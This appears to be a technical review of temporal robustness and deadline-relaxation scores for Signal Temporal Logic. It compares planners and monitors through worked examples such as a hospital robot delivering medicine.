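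### The drone and surveillance plans of 2021

Rodionova and colleagues first tested their program on a simulated drone that moves only up and down. The drone had to stay at or above an altitude of 20 from step 20 to step 30, and at or below 10 from step 60 to step 70. The solver found the best plan, which had a θ⁺ of 23, in 0.34 seconds. The drone stays above 20 until step 53, so it could run the whole plan up to 23 steps early and still be high enough at step 30.

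The drone also had a speed limit of 1.5 units per step, which Rodionova and colleagues kept out of the formula. A rule that applies until the last step of the record always has a θ⁺ of 0 or less, because there are no later readings to count. Including the speed limit would have held the whole mission's score at 0.

In their second test, two robots shared the job of watching an area. At least one of them had to visit it in the first 20 steps and again in the next 20, and both had to keep to recharging schedules. The program had 2,750 0/1 variables and 858 other integer variables. The solver took 49.69 seconds to find the best θ⁺, which was 14, but only 2.12 seconds to find a plan with a θ⁺ of exactly 5. A hospital that knows its robots are rarely more than five minutes off schedule could therefore save most of the computing time by fixing the margin in advance.

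A program's size is a poor predictor of its solving time. The versions with margins of 14 and 5 had the same number of variables. Adding a speed limit for the two robots made the program slightly larger but cut the solving time to 29.08 seconds, and the margin stayed at 14.

### Starting early and running late

A θ⁺ of 23 protects the drone only if it runs early. The drone is still at or above 20 at step 53, and at 1.5 units per step it needs at least seven steps to descend to 10. It therefore cannot reach 10 before step 60, when the second requirement begins, so running one step late would break that requirement.

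θ⁻ protects against delays. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers robots that learn by trial and error, and considers only delays because they are more common in practice.

In 2023, Rodionova and colleagues compared scores by planning the same robot trip three times, maximising a different score each time. The robot had to reach zone A between steps 10 and 14 and zone B between steps 19 and 23. The combined score covers shifts both earlier and later in time.

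| Score maximised | θ⁺ | θ⁻ | Combined score | Computation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ⁺ | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.95 s |
| θ⁻ | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4.78 s |
| Combined score | 6 | 4 | 4 | 12.36 s |

The plan with the highest θ⁺ kept the robot in zone A until step 20 and brought it to zone B at step 23, the last permitted moment, so any delay would have made the plan fail. The plan with the highest combined score could run up to four steps early or late, but took about four times as long to compute.

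In a second test, two drones had to keep a region under watch from step 11 to step 30, and each also had a task elsewhere. The best combined score was 3, which took 35.74 seconds to find. The region stays covered even if one drone is three steps early and the other is three steps late.

For the medicine delivery, maximising either θ⁺ or θ⁻ alone would waste the robot's time. The highest possible θ⁺ is 40, which the robot gets by staying at the bedside from minute 20 until the record ends at minute 60. The highest possible θ⁻ is 28, which it gets by leaving the dock at once, arriving at minute 2 and waiting until minute 30. Both margins are large because the robot stands beside the bed for at least 28 minutes, when it could be making other deliveries.

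### Planning without fixed time steps

Using one set of variables per time step makes the program very large for long missions. *Time-Robust Path Planning with Piece-Wise Linear Trajectory for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Le, Noorani and colleagues, 2024) describes a path as a short list of waypoints, each with a position and a time, joined by straight segments. The planner chooses both the positions and the times. The size of the program depends on the number of waypoints rather than the length of the mission, and margins need not be whole numbers of steps.

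In a 300-second mission, the newer method took 160 seconds to compute a plan with 27 waypoints and a θ⁺ of 17.7 seconds. A program with one-second steps took 630 seconds to reach a θ⁺ of 17 seconds. In a 200-second puzzle in which the robot had to collect keys before passing through doors, the fixed-step program found no plan within 1,000 seconds. The newer method took 251 seconds to find a plan with 35 waypoints and a margin of 10 seconds.

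The user has to guess how many waypoints to allow, and the guess can greatly affect the margin. In another mission, 23 waypoints gave a margin of 0.2 seconds and 25 gave 9.7 seconds, while increasing the number to 30 brought no further gain. These tests also maximised θ⁺, so the margins are for early starts. Le and colleagues define θ⁻ in the same way for delays.

Real robots cannot turn sharp corners at full speed, so other planners use smooth curves. In *Temporally Robust Multi-Agent STL Motion Planning in Continuous Time*, Verhagen, Lindemann and Tumova (2023) plan for several robots at once and treat the shape of each curve separately from the speed along it. They report that this is considerably faster than using fixed time steps.

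Pries, Verhagen and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Robust Temporal Logic Planning via ADMM-based Trajectory Optimization*, avoid the mixed-integer program. Their planner alternates between smoothing the path and searching a graph of the discrete choices, such as which side of an obstacle to pass on. It can add a time margin by shortening a window equally at both ends. In the medicine example, the best time for a brief visit would then be minute 25, with five minutes to spare on either side, and the robot would not need to wait by the bed.

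Pries and colleagues compared their planner with a mixed-integer program that used straight segments. Their planner solved each of the five test tasks in under eight seconds, while the mixed-integer program reached its 1,200-second limit on two. On the three tasks that both solved, the new planner's time margins were about a third smaller. Pries and colleagues call these margins near-optimal, which seems generous, although smooth paths are harder to plan and may not allow the full margin. The method isn't guaranteed to find the best plan, but its advantage is that it can handle large problems. It planned a drone's rescue mission through a cave in 257 seconds, using a graph with 28 million combinations of place and task stage.

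### Random delays

A five-minute margin is more useful if one knows how often delays exceed five minutes. Lindemann, Rodionova and Pappas (2022), in *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals*, treat the robot's behaviour as random, so its time robustness varies from run to run. They summarise this variation with measures from finance, such as value-at-risk, which is the level that a loss stays at or below with a chosen probability. The loss here is the negative of the time robustness.

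Suppose the medicine robot has at least five minutes to spare on 95% of its trips, and exactly five at the cut-off. Its value-at-risk at the 95% level is then −5. Lindemann and colleagues proved that additional timing errors raise this figure by no more than the largest possible error. If a new lift can shift the robot's timing by up to three minutes, the figure is at most −2, so the robot still has at least two minutes to spare on 95% of its trips. The hospital can calculate this bound from the longest possible delay, without knowing how likely each delay is.

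Their scores shift parts of the robot's state, rather than predicates, either earlier or later in time. In one example, two oscillating signals must stay close together for a short period. The requirement still holds after shifts of up to 12 steps if the signals shift together, but only up to 3 if they shift separately. Separate shifts also take much more computing. To check every shift of up to 10 steps, a program needs at most 21 shifted copies of the record if the two signals shift together, and at most 441 if they shift separately.

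The analysis covers cases where a robot's whole motion shifts earlier or later by the same amount, such as when it leaves late. It does not cover changes in speed, such as when a failing battery makes the robot fall further behind as the trip goes on.

### Faulty clocks

A robot can also miss its deadlines because its clock is wrong. Malik (2026) tested this in simulation in *Geometric Controller Synthesis for Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic*. The robot had to visit two waypoints and return to base while avoiding three fixed and three moving obstacles. For the controllers that used a clock, the time windows were 0 to 5.5, 5.5 to 10.5 and 10.5 to 15.5 seconds.

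In weighted event STL, each time window begins with an event, such as reaching the previous waypoint. When that event occurs, Malik's own controller uses the distance to the next target and the time allowed to set how fast the robot must approach. After that, it uses only the positions of the robot and the obstacles and does not track elapsed time.

Malik compared it with two controllers that do use a clock. One uses time-varying barrier functions, constraints that change as the deadline approaches. The other uses model predictive control, which repeatedly solves a mixed-integer program for the next stretch of the path. In a first trial with clock faults, both crashed because no control input could satisfy their constraints. For the main tests, Malik let them miss targets at a penalty but still forbade collisions.

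There were four kinds of fault, with five runs of each:

- an offset of up to 1.5 seconds in either direction
- drift, with the clock running up to 20% slow or fast
- three sudden jumps of up to one second each
- a freeze lasting 20 to 50 time steps

The barrier-function controller failed to reach its targets under three of the four faults, though it generally avoided collisions. The predictive controller missed the first two waypoints under offsets, jumps and drift, and the 95% confidence interval for its safety margin extended into the collision zone under all four faults. Malik's controller behaved exactly as it did with a working clock. It was also the fastest, with a median of 3.90 milliseconds per decision, compared with 7.39 for the barrier-function controller and 492.04 for the predictive one.

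However, Malik's controller and the barrier-function controller also arrived late in the fault-free run, while the predictive controller reached all three targets early. Malik writes that the new controller met its deadlines under the faults, but if it behaved exactly as it did in the fault-free run, it must have been late there too. The tests show that the controller is immune to clock faults, but they don't show that it meets its deadlines.

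Neither of the other controllers maximised time robustness, so the experiment does not show how well a plan with a time margin would have coped. A brief visit planned for the middle of a five-second window can be up to 2.5 seconds early or late, which is more than the largest offset. Drift is harder to absorb because the error keeps growing. If the clock ran 20% slow, a robot due at base at 13 seconds would arrive at 16.25 seconds, after the window had closed.

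A controller without a clock also cannot measure how late it is. For cases where the robot cannot reach a target in time, Malik derives a limit on its distance from the target at the deadline rather than on its delay.

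## Scoring how long a requirement holds or stays broken

A medicine delivery is complete as soon as it happens, so a single number of minutes can describe how late it was. Other tasks have to continue for a while, such as when a robot carrying a heart monitor must be at a patient's bedside from minute 30 to minute 60. "Late" could then mean the delay before the robot first arrives or the total time it is missing. How long the robot stays after arriving also matters.

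Robot A arrives at minute 32, leaves at minute 36, then returns at minute 50 and stays until minute 60. Robot B arrives at minute 40 and stays to the end.

| Minutes | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Delay until first arrival | 2 | 10 |
| Total absence | 16 | 10 |
| Length of first stay | 4 | 20 |

Robot A is better on delay, and robot B is better on total absence and length of stay. Total absence and length of stay can also rank robots differently. A robot that arrived at minute 30 but left for the last minute of every five would be absent for six minutes in total, less than robot B, but its first stay would last only four minutes.

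Time robustness does not directly measure any of these quantities. θ⁺ scores a G formula by its worst moment, so it measures the longest unbroken absence, which is 14 minutes for robot A and 10 for robot B. Halder and colleagues list many alternative scores for STL, including averages, running totals and combinations of a violation's size and duration.

### Averaged STL

*Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (Akazaki and Hasuo, 2015) added averaged versions of the time operators to STL. One of its examples is an airbag that must open within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking. An airbag that opens after 1 millisecond is better than one that opens after 9.99, but both satisfy an ordinary F formula equally.

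The averaged F operator takes the score of F[a,τ] φ at every moment τ in the window from a to b and averages the results. F[a,τ] φ is true if φ has become true by τ, so the average is higher the earlier φ becomes true. Suppose "bedside" scores +1 when true and −1 when false, and the window runs from minute 20 to minute 30. For a visit at minute 25, F[20,τ] bedside is false for the first half of the window and true for the second half, so the average is 0.

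Akazaki and Hasuo compute two scores. The positive score replaces negative values with zero before averaging, and the negative score replaces positive values with zero. The visit at minute 25 therefore scores 0.5 and −0.5. With a single average, positive and negative values could cancel out. A visit at minute 28 would average −0.6, although the robot was on time.

Averaged F rewards early completion, but its positive score is 0 for every late visit. To soften a deadline, Akazaki and Hasuo combine an ordinary F up to the deadline with an averaged F over an extension period. In the medicine example, with an extension to minute 60, the formula is "F[20,30] bedside or averaged F[30,60] bedside".

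| Case | Positive score, averaged F[20,30] | Positive score, softened deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Visit at minute 25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Visit at minute 30 | 0 | 1 |
| Visit at minute 31 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Visit at minute 50 | 0 | 0.33 |
| No visit | 0 | 0 |

The softened deadline gives different scores to the last-minute success and the one-minute miss. It also gives "never" a finite score, so one failed delivery does not ruin a day's average. But someone has to choose the length of the extension, and the scores depend on that choice. A visit at minute 61 scores the same as no visit, and extending the deadline to minute 90 would raise the score for minute 50 to 0.67. A positive score shows only that the robot came before the extension ran out, so it may still have missed the original deadline.

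Persistence can be scored so that a longer stay earns a higher score. A formula can require the robot to stay at the bedside for 10 minutes, and preferably for 20, by joining G[0,10] bedside to an averaged G[10,20] bedside, with both intervals counted from its arrival. A stay of 10 minutes has a positive score of 0, a stay of 15 minutes scores 0.5, and a stay of 20 minutes or more scores 1.

When a predicate is simply true or false, averaged F depends only on the first success and averaged G only on the first failure. Neither operator measures total time. Over the half hour from minute 30, averaged F gives robot A a positive score of 0.93 and robot B 0.67, because it doesn't count robot A's 14-minute absence after its first visit.

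Akazaki and Hasuo designed these scores for falsification, an automated search for inputs that make a system violate its specification. The search program simulates the system with one input, scores the result, and uses the score to choose the next input. Akazaki and Hasuo tested the method on a model of a car's automatic transmission, with up to 1,000 simulations per attempt.

In one problem, the program had to find throttle and brake inputs that put the car into fourth gear within four seconds. It failed in all 20 attempts with the ordinary formula but succeeded in 17 of 20 with an averaged one. The ordinary formula gives the same score to an input that reaches fourth gear after six seconds as to one that never reaches it. Under the averaged formula, the car should stay out of fourth gear for four seconds and preferably for ten, so an input that reaches it after six seconds scores closer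 to a violation than one that reaches it after nine. In another problem, about keeping the engine below 2,000 revolutions per minute for 40 seconds, successes rose from 32 to 81 out of 100.

The averaged formula did not always help. When the car had to exceed 85 km/h within ten seconds without overrevving the engine, each formula succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts, and the averaged one needed slightly more simulations. Akazaki and Hasuo report no big difference in the time per simulation, but in two of the six problems it was roughly 40 to 50% longer with the averaged formula. The experiments are good evidence that partial credit for timing helps a search program, but they do not test whether the scores match anyone's judgement of how bad a delay is.

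### Recovering and then holding

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, score the delay before recovery and the length of success separately. They define resilience as recovering from a violation of the requirement φ within time α and then satisfying φ for at least time β, counting only the first recovery. In STL, this is "not φ until[0,α] G[0,β) φ", where the round bracket means φ may fail again at exactly β.

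- t_rec is the time until φ first becomes true, or 0 if it is already true.
- t_dur is how long φ then stays true.
- The score is the pair (α − t_rec, t_dur − β).

The first number, recoverability, measures how much earlier than required the system recovered. The second, durability, measures how much longer than required the recovery lasted. If the heart monitor has to arrive within 5 minutes of minute 30 and stay for at least 10 minutes, robot A scores (3, −6) and robot B scores (−5, 10).

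For the medicine delivery, t_rec equals tardiness. If φ is "the medicine has arrived" and the evaluation starts at the deadline, t_rec is 0 for visits at minutes 25 and 30, 1 for minute 31 and 20 for minute 50. This avoids the tie at zero in θ⁺, which Chen and colleagues give as one reason for not using time robustness. If the medicine never arrives, t_rec depends on when recording stops, as θ⁺ does.

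### Comparing pairs of scores

Suppose one robot arrives after 4 minutes and stays for 11, which gives (1, 1). Another arrives after 6 minutes and stays for 12, which gives (−1, 2). The usual way to compare pairs is Pareto dominance, which prefers one pair to another only if it is at least as good on both numbers and better on at least one. The first robot is better on arrival and the second on length of stay, so neither dominates, even though the first met both requirements and the second arrived too late.

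Chen, Paoletti and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use these two pairs to explain the ordering from the earlier paper. It has two steps:

1. Replace each number with its sign (+1, 0 or −1) and add the two signs. The pair with the larger sum is better.
2. If the sums are equal, use Pareto dominance.

The signs of (1, 1) add up to 2 and those of (−1, 2) add up to 0, so (1, 1) is better. For robots A and B, the signs of each pair add up to 0 and neither pair dominates the other, so they cannot be ranked. When a larger formula produces several pairs that cannot be ranked, its score is the set of all those pairs.

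The first step can give odd results when robots miss a requirement. A robot that arrives one minute too late and leaves one minute too soon scores (−1, −1), and the signs sum to −2. A robot that arrives 20 minutes too late but stays a minute longer than required scores (−20, 1), and the signs sum to 0, so it ranks higher. Meeting one requirement by any margin outweighs any difference in how badly the robots missed the other. A robot that meets both limits exactly scores (0, 0), which satisfies the formula but doesn't outrank (−1, 2), because the signs of both scores sum to 0.

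### One flight with two different scores

The scores also depend on the requirement's wording. Chen, Lin and colleagues simulated a drone delivering packages to two rooftops during a 130-second flight, with α and β both set to 4 seconds. The drone had to stay at least 1.5 metres from buildings, but it wobbled under its load and repeatedly came too close.

They first scored recovery of the whole rule, "keep your distance for the next 130 seconds". The rule became true only after the last breach, so the score was (−73.3, 48.7), meaning the recovery came more than a minute too late. They then required the drone to recover from every breach within 4 seconds. One of the worst pairs was (−0.25, 5.8), meaning the drone took a quarter of a second too long. Both scores are correct, but someone who saw only the first might think the drone had flown dangerously close to a building for over a minute.

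The second wording has its own problem at the end of the record. The drone never broke its height limit, but it scored (4, −4) on the "every moment" version of that rule because, at the last moment of the flight, there was no time left to hold the requirement. A monitor would need to ignore the last β seconds or record for longer.

### Choosing between a fast and a lasting recovery

Chen, Paoletti and colleagues built a controller that finds every plan that no other plan beats under this ordering. In a lane-keeping test, a car started outside its lane and had to return within 1.8 seconds and then stay for 2.5 seconds. No plan met both requirements. The fastest returned the car to the lane after 1.6 seconds, but the car overshot and left again 0.2 seconds later. The slowest took 2 seconds to return the car, then kept it in the lane for 4 seconds.

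The same conflict arose with two delivery robots that had deadlines at two sites and needed to keep their batteries charged. The requirement had to become true within 25 time steps and stay true for 20. If one robot skipped charging, the requirement became true after 16 steps but lasted for only 15, because the battery ran down. If that robot charged first, the requirement became true after 29 steps and lasted for 24.

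The controller therefore needs a further rule for choosing a plan. Chen, Paoletti and colleagues tried four, which favoured fast recovery, lasting recovery, whichever of the two was harder to achieve, or the plan closest to the ideal pair of scores. The scores themselves don't determine which rule to prefer. The calculation is also slow for complex tasks, averaging 11.5 seconds per control action for the delivery robots compared with 78 milliseconds for the car.

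### Counting total time across interruptions

Robot A was at the bedside for 14 of the 30 minutes and robot B for 20, but the pairs above count only the first stay. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds an operator C to STL that counts all the time a formula is true within a window, including time after interruptions. Cτ[a,b] φ is true if φ holds for at least τ time steps between a and b. If the patient needs at least 15 minutes of monitoring, robot B passes and robot A fails by one minute.

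The same operator can set an upper limit on time in violation, because the requirement is either met or violated at every moment. For example, requiring the robot to be away from the bedside for at most 15 of the 30 minutes is the same as requiring it to be there for at least 15.

The C operator's numerical score is the τ-th largest space robustness in the window. In one example, a signal must exceed 1 in at least four of seven readings, and the margins are 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, −1 and 4. The fourth largest is 3 (the paper prints 4), so at least four readings stay above the limit if each reading changes by less than 3.

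Like ordinary space robustness, this score does not measure time. Robot A was one minute short, but at the speed used earlier its score is −19, because its fifteenth-closest reading was 20 metres from the bed. To grade the shortfall in minutes, a hospital would have to report the count itself, 14 of the required 15.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested the operator on records where short violations add up. An artificial pancreas, which gives insulin automatically, should control a patient's blood glucose so that it is above 180 milligrams per decilitre for less than a quarter of the day, or 360 minutes. In one simulated day, glucose was too high for 170, 130 and 80 minutes. Each period was well under the limit, and the first two together lasted 300 minutes, but the total passed 360 during the third, at about 20:55.

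As data arrive, their monitor tracks the range of scores the finished record could still receive and stops once the whole range is positive or negative. They also tested it on a simulated power grid, where the voltage may exceed 1.7 times its normal peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in any minute, with similar limits at other levels. Simulating 100 one-minute records in full took 5,370 seconds. Stopping early cut this to 2,975 seconds, and the monitor itself used about 200 seconds.

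The monitor saved much less simulation time in the pancreas test. For the three combined glucose limits, it cut the time to simulate 100 records from 11.62 to 10.14 seconds but took 92 seconds to run, so it is a poor way to speed up simulations of this kind. It would still suit monitoring a real patient, since it needs about one second of computing for a day of readings and can raise an alarm before the day is over.

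The C operator does not record how the time is spread out. Fifteen minutes at the bedside in one stretch count the same as fifteen one-minute visits, even though the short visits may be useless if the monitor needs several minutes to take a reading.

### Repeated deadlines

A robot that brings medicine every few hours has a series of deadlines, and a hospital may tolerate an occasional miss. Real-time computing has a name for such requirements, *weakly hard* constraints. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) gives four forms, each of which applies to any k jobs in a row:

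- at least h deadlines met
- at most m deadlines missed
- at least h deadlines met consecutively
- at most m deadlines missed consecutively

If h = k − m, requiring at least h of every k deadlines to be met is the same as allowing at most m of every k to be missed. For example, "at least eight of every ten met" means "at most two of every ten missed". In *Global Scheduling of Weakly-Hard Real-Time Tasks using Job-Level Priority Classes* (2024), a hard deadline is the special case that allows no misses in a window of one job. *SAW* (2020), which describes a tool for checking the safety of weakly-hard systems, contrasts weakly-hard deadlines with soft ones, where any miss is allowed. Engineers can prove that a system stays safe if its misses are limited, but not if it may miss every deadline.

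Whether a task passes can depend on the limit chosen. *Probabilistic Safe WCET Estimation for Weakly Hard Real-Time Systems at Design Stages* (2023) gives the example of a task that misses its first two deadlines. The task fails if the limit is one miss in four and passes if the limit is two in four. It also matters whether the misses are consecutive, so Lipari and Palopoli combine constraints, for example at most two misses in ten and never two in a row. If a patient takes a drug every four hours, two late doses in a row may be harmful even if two separate ones are harmless.

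Like the unit penalty, these constraints count misses but don't measure how late they are. Lipari and Palopoli treat a limit on tardiness as a separate type of requirement, and a hospital could impose both kinds.

The rule behind the C operator suggests a way to score such a constraint in minutes. Each delivery gets its number of minutes to spare, negative if it was late, and the score is the eighth largest of every ten. Suppose ten deliveries had 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, −1 and −40 minutes to spare. The score is 1, so every delivery could have come a minute later and eight would still have been on time. The score would also be 1 if the delivery that was forty minutes late had been only two minutes late.

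## Temporal relaxation: how far a deadline must move

Temporal relaxation is the change to a formula's time windows that would make the robot's unchanged behaviour satisfy the formula. If the deadline is minute 30 and the medicine arrives at minute 50, the deadline has to move 20 minutes. Time robustness instead keeps the deadline fixed and measures how far the robot's behaviour can shift.

For a single delivery, moving the deadline later and moving the visit earlier give almost the same number, but the two can differ when a robot has several tasks. Suppose a second patient needs a visit between minutes 5 and 10. The robot makes that visit at minute 10, then brings the first patient's medicine at minute 50. Shifting the whole record 20 minutes earlier would fix the late delivery but put the other visit before its window opens, so no single shift satisfies both requirements. Relaxation adjusts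 each window separately, so the first patient's deadline moves 20 minutes later and the second patient's window stays the same.

A relaxed deadline is also easier to act on than a robustness score. A nurse can plan around medicine that will come by minute 50, but would first have to work out what a score of −19 means.

### Tasks, windows and sequences

Vasile, Aksaray and Belta (2016), in *Time Window Temporal Logic*, describe a language whose deadlines are easy to relax. Time window temporal logic (TWTL) is meant for robots that do one task after another. It has the usual "not", "and" and "or", plus three operators of its own:

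- *Hold*: Hᵈ s means that s stays true for d time steps. H⁵ bedside is a five-minute stay, and H⁰ bedside is a single reading at the bedside.
- *Within*: [φ]^[a,b] means that the robot does all of φ between a and b.
- *Concatenation*: φ · ψ means that the robot completes φ and then starts on ψ. The windows in ψ count from the end of φ.

In TWTL, the medicine delivery is written [H⁰ bedside]^[20,30]. If the robot has to wait five minutes while a nurse unloads it, the formula becomes [H⁵ bedside]^[20,30]. The same requirement in STL is F[20,25] G[0,5] bedside. The F window covers only the start of the stay, so the person writing the formula has to subtract the five minutes from the deadline. The second number in the TWTL window is the time by which the robot must have finished, like the deadline on a timetable.

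### Replacing b by b + τ

A relaxation replaces the deadline b of each window with b + τ, where τ can differ between windows. The start of each window stays fixed.

- If τ is negative, the new deadline is earlier. Any behaviour that meets it also meets the original.
- If τ is zero, the deadline has not changed.
- If τ is positive, the robot may finish after the original deadline.

Each window must remain long enough for its task. A five-minute stay that starts at minute 20 or later ends at minute 25 or later, so τ must be at least −5.

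The smallest τ that a record satisfies measures how early or late the robot was. For the medicine, it is −5 if the robot visits at minute 25, 0 at minute 30, 1 at minute 31 and 20 at minute 50. These values equal the lateness. They distinguish the success at minute 30 from the miss at minute 31, which both had a θ⁺ of zero, and they do not depend on when recording stops. If the robot never comes, no finite τ is enough.

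Relaxation differs from lateness when the robot comes too early. In TWTL, if a robot visits at minute 10 and leaves, no extension of the deadline can make the visit count, because the window still starts at minute 20. The visit is therefore classed with no visit, although it was a near miss under θ⁻.

When a formula has several windows, Vasile and colleagues take the largest τ as the overall relaxation. If this value is zero or less, the robot met every deadline. If it is positive, it gives the longest overrun but not the number of late tasks.

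Vasile and colleagues' program for computing τ from a record marks an unfinished task with −∞, only to show that the task has no τ value. On the relaxation scale, −∞ would be the best possible result, so a hospital that ranked its deliveries from best to worst by this number would put the abandoned ones first. When planning a path, Vasile and colleagues instead assign +∞ to an impossible task.

### One automaton for every deadline

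Vasile and colleagues translate the formula into a finite automaton so that they can find τ without testing one deadline after another. The automaton is a set of states with rules for moving between them as the readings arrive. A record satisfies the formula if its readings move the automaton to its final state.

For the relaxed medicine delivery, the automaton has 22 states. The first 20 count off minutes 0 to 19. The next is a waiting state, where the automaton remains until the first reading at the bedside moves it to the final state. If that reading comes at minute 50, τ is 50 − 30 = 20.

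The deadline appears only in that subtraction, so the same 22 states work for a deadline of minute 30 or minute 3,000. An automaton for the original formula needs eleven waiting states, one for each minute from 20 to 30, because it must reject the record once the deadline passes. If the task is a longer stay, an interruption returns the relaxed automaton to its waiting state, and the robot can try again any number of times.

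Vasile and colleagues work through a formula with four conditions. A robot must hold A for two steps by step 6. It must then either hold B for one step by step 3 or hold C for one step between steps 1 and 4. Finally, it must hold D for one step by step 6. In their record, counting each part from the end of the one before, A finishes at step 3, B and C both finish at step 2, and D finishes at step 2. The relaxations are

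- A: 3 − 6 = −3
- B: 2 − 3 = −1
- C: 2 − 4 = −2
- D: 2 − 6 = −4 (the paper prints −3)

Only one of B and C is necessary, so "or" takes the smaller value, −2. The overall relaxation is the largest of −3, −2 and −4, which is −2. The robot could have satisfied the formula even with every deadline two steps earlier.

A planner can combine the automaton with a map and search for the path with the lowest relaxation. Vasile and colleagues did this for a robot that moves between a base and four other places. The map had 27 states after they divided each journey into single time steps, and the combined graph had 204. The best plan for the same formula chose C over B and also had a relaxation of −2. The search time does not grow with the deadlines either.

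They also use relaxation to work out deadlines from examples. In a small test, a robot had to do two tasks in sequence, and four records were labeled "good" or "bad". The two good records needed deadlines of 2 and 3 steps. One bad record needed 3 and 2, and the other needed 2 and 4. The program chose deadlines of 2 and 3, which accept both good records and reject both bad ones. A ward could use the same method if its nurses knew which past deliveries had been acceptable but had never written down a deadline. But the program chooses each deadline separately, so it may miss a better combination.

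### Making up lost time

Because TWTL counts each window from the end of the previous task, a robot can miss an intermediate deadline and still deliver on time. Suppose it has to collect medicine from the pharmacy within 10 minutes and then reach the bedside within another 19. The formula for this task, [H⁰ pharmacy]^[0,10] · [H⁰ bedside]^[0,19], allows at most 10 + 19 + 1 = 30 minutes, including one minute for the step between tasks. *Adaptive Bi-Level Multi-Robot Task Allocation and Learning under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the same kind of formula for a pickup followed by a delivery.

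If the robot leaves the pharmacy late, at minute 18, but reaches the bedside at minute 30, the two relaxations are 8 and −8. The overall relaxation is 8, although the patient gets the medicine on time.

*Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (2024) permits a relaxation only if the total time allowed does not increase, so other tasks have to make up for any delay. Here the relaxed windows allow 18 + 11 + 1 = 30 minutes, the same as before, so the relaxation is acceptable. If the robot had arrived at minute 31, the total would have been 31 and the rule would have excluded the relaxation. The rule suits a hospital that cares only when the medicine arrives, but if the pharmacy closes at minute 10, the first relaxation matters as well.

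### A TWTL planner with fixed deadlines

Some TWTL planners do not relax deadlines. *Robustness-Based Synthesis for Time Window Temporal Logic Specifications via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Smith, Ahmad and Leahy, 2026) looks for the plan with the highest robustness, using a score from *Robustness Measures and Monitors for Time Window Temporal Logic* (2023). A hold gets the lowest predicate value during the stay. A window gets the score of the best start time within it. A sequence is split into two parts and gets the lower of their scores, with the split placed where that score is highest.

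This score measures distance rather than time, because the predicate values depend on how far the robot is inside or outside a region and the deadlines stay fixed. In the medicine example, it would equal the space robustness of the STL formula.

Smith and colleagues tested the planner on a robot that had to stay in three regions in turn, with windows of 8, 10 and 11 steps, and avoid an obstacle for 50 steps. Their controller replans at every step, but only to the end of the current task. It therefore plans at most 11 steps ahead instead of 50, which cuts the number of 0/1 variables from about 150 to about 30. When a disturbance pushed the robot off course at step 6, a robot following its original plan failed, while the controller replanned and completed all three tasks.

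Replanning can prevent a missed deadline, but if the controller finds no plan with a positive score, it reports that the task is infeasible and stops without scoring the missed deadline. A hospital would then need a relaxation method.

### A relaxation score for STL

*Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2022) defines a relaxation score for STL that runs from 0, for a requirement that needs no change, to 1, for one the robot abandons.

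The method relaxes F by widening its window, which gives the event more time to happen. It relaxes G by shrinking its window, so that the condition has to hold for less time.

The score is the size of the change divided by the size of the original window. The medicine window has eleven readings, from minute 20 to minute 30. Including a visit at minute 31 extends the window by one reading, so the visit scores 1/11, or about 0.09. If the formula has several subtasks, the overall score is the average of their scores.

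The user also sets a tolerance, which limits how far a window may change. With a tolerance of 1, which the table uses, a window may grow by its own length, so the medicine could be up to 11 minutes late. If a subtask would need more than the tolerance allows, the method removes it from the formula and gives it a score of 1.

| Case | θ⁺ | τ in TWTL | STL relaxation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit at minute 25 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
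| Visit at minute 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Visit at minute 31 | 0 | 1 | 1/11 |
| Visit at minute 50 | −19 | 20 | 1 |
| No visit | −30 | none | 1 |

The STL score does not count spare time, so both punctual visits score 0. Like τ, it distinguishes them from the visit at minute 31. It also gives "never" a finite value that does not depend on the length of the recording.

The drawback is that a visit 20 minutes late now scores the same as no visit. A visit at minute 50 would need 20 extra readings on a window of eleven, which exceeds the tolerance. From minute 42 onward, a planner that minimises this score has no reason to send the robot. A higher tolerance would move that point later, and a lower one would move it earlier. Whoever sets the tolerance should therefore know that it determines when a late delivery stops being worth making.

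Shrinking a G window can also remove readings taken while the robot was present. In the earlier heart monitor example, the requirement was G[30,60] bedside, which covers 31 readings. Robot B arrived at minute 40 and stayed, so the window would have to lose its first 10 readings, or about 0.32 of the total. Robot A was at the bedside from minute 32 to 36 and again from minute 50. If the window can shrink from either end, the longest part that robot A covers is minutes 50 to 60, which loses 20 readings, or about 0.65. Robot A was absent for only 16 minutes, but its first short stay doesn't count because the shortened window must be continuous.

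### Relaxing three tasks at once

Buyukkocak and Aksaray tested the score on a robot with three tasks that it could not complete within their windows. They compared a planner that minimises relaxation with planners that maximise θ⁺ or θ⁻, and calculated the relaxation score of each plan.

| What the planner optimised | Relaxation score | Solver time |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxation (minimised) | 0.277 | 39.2 s |
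| θ⁺ (maximised) | 0.465 | 1,118.6 s |
| θ⁻ (maximised) | 0.461 | 632.9 s |

The score of 0.277 is the average of three relaxed windows:

| Task | Readings in the original window | Change in steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 4 | 4/11 = 0.364 |
| Second | 11 | 2 | 2/11 = 0.182 |
| Third | 21 | 6 | 6/21 = 0.286 |

The scores add up to 0.831, and a third of that is 0.277. The third window changed by the most steps, but the first has the highest score because it was only about half as long. However, a patient waiting for a painkiller has no reason to mind a six-minute delay less because the original window was long.

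As expected, the planner that minimises relaxation got the lowest relaxation score, and the other two plans scored about two thirds higher. One likely reason is that θ⁺ and θ⁻ take the lowest score when tasks are joined by "and", so once the worst task is as good as it can be, improving the other two tasks does not raise the overall score. As in the medicine example, θ⁻ also does not measure how late a delayed task is.

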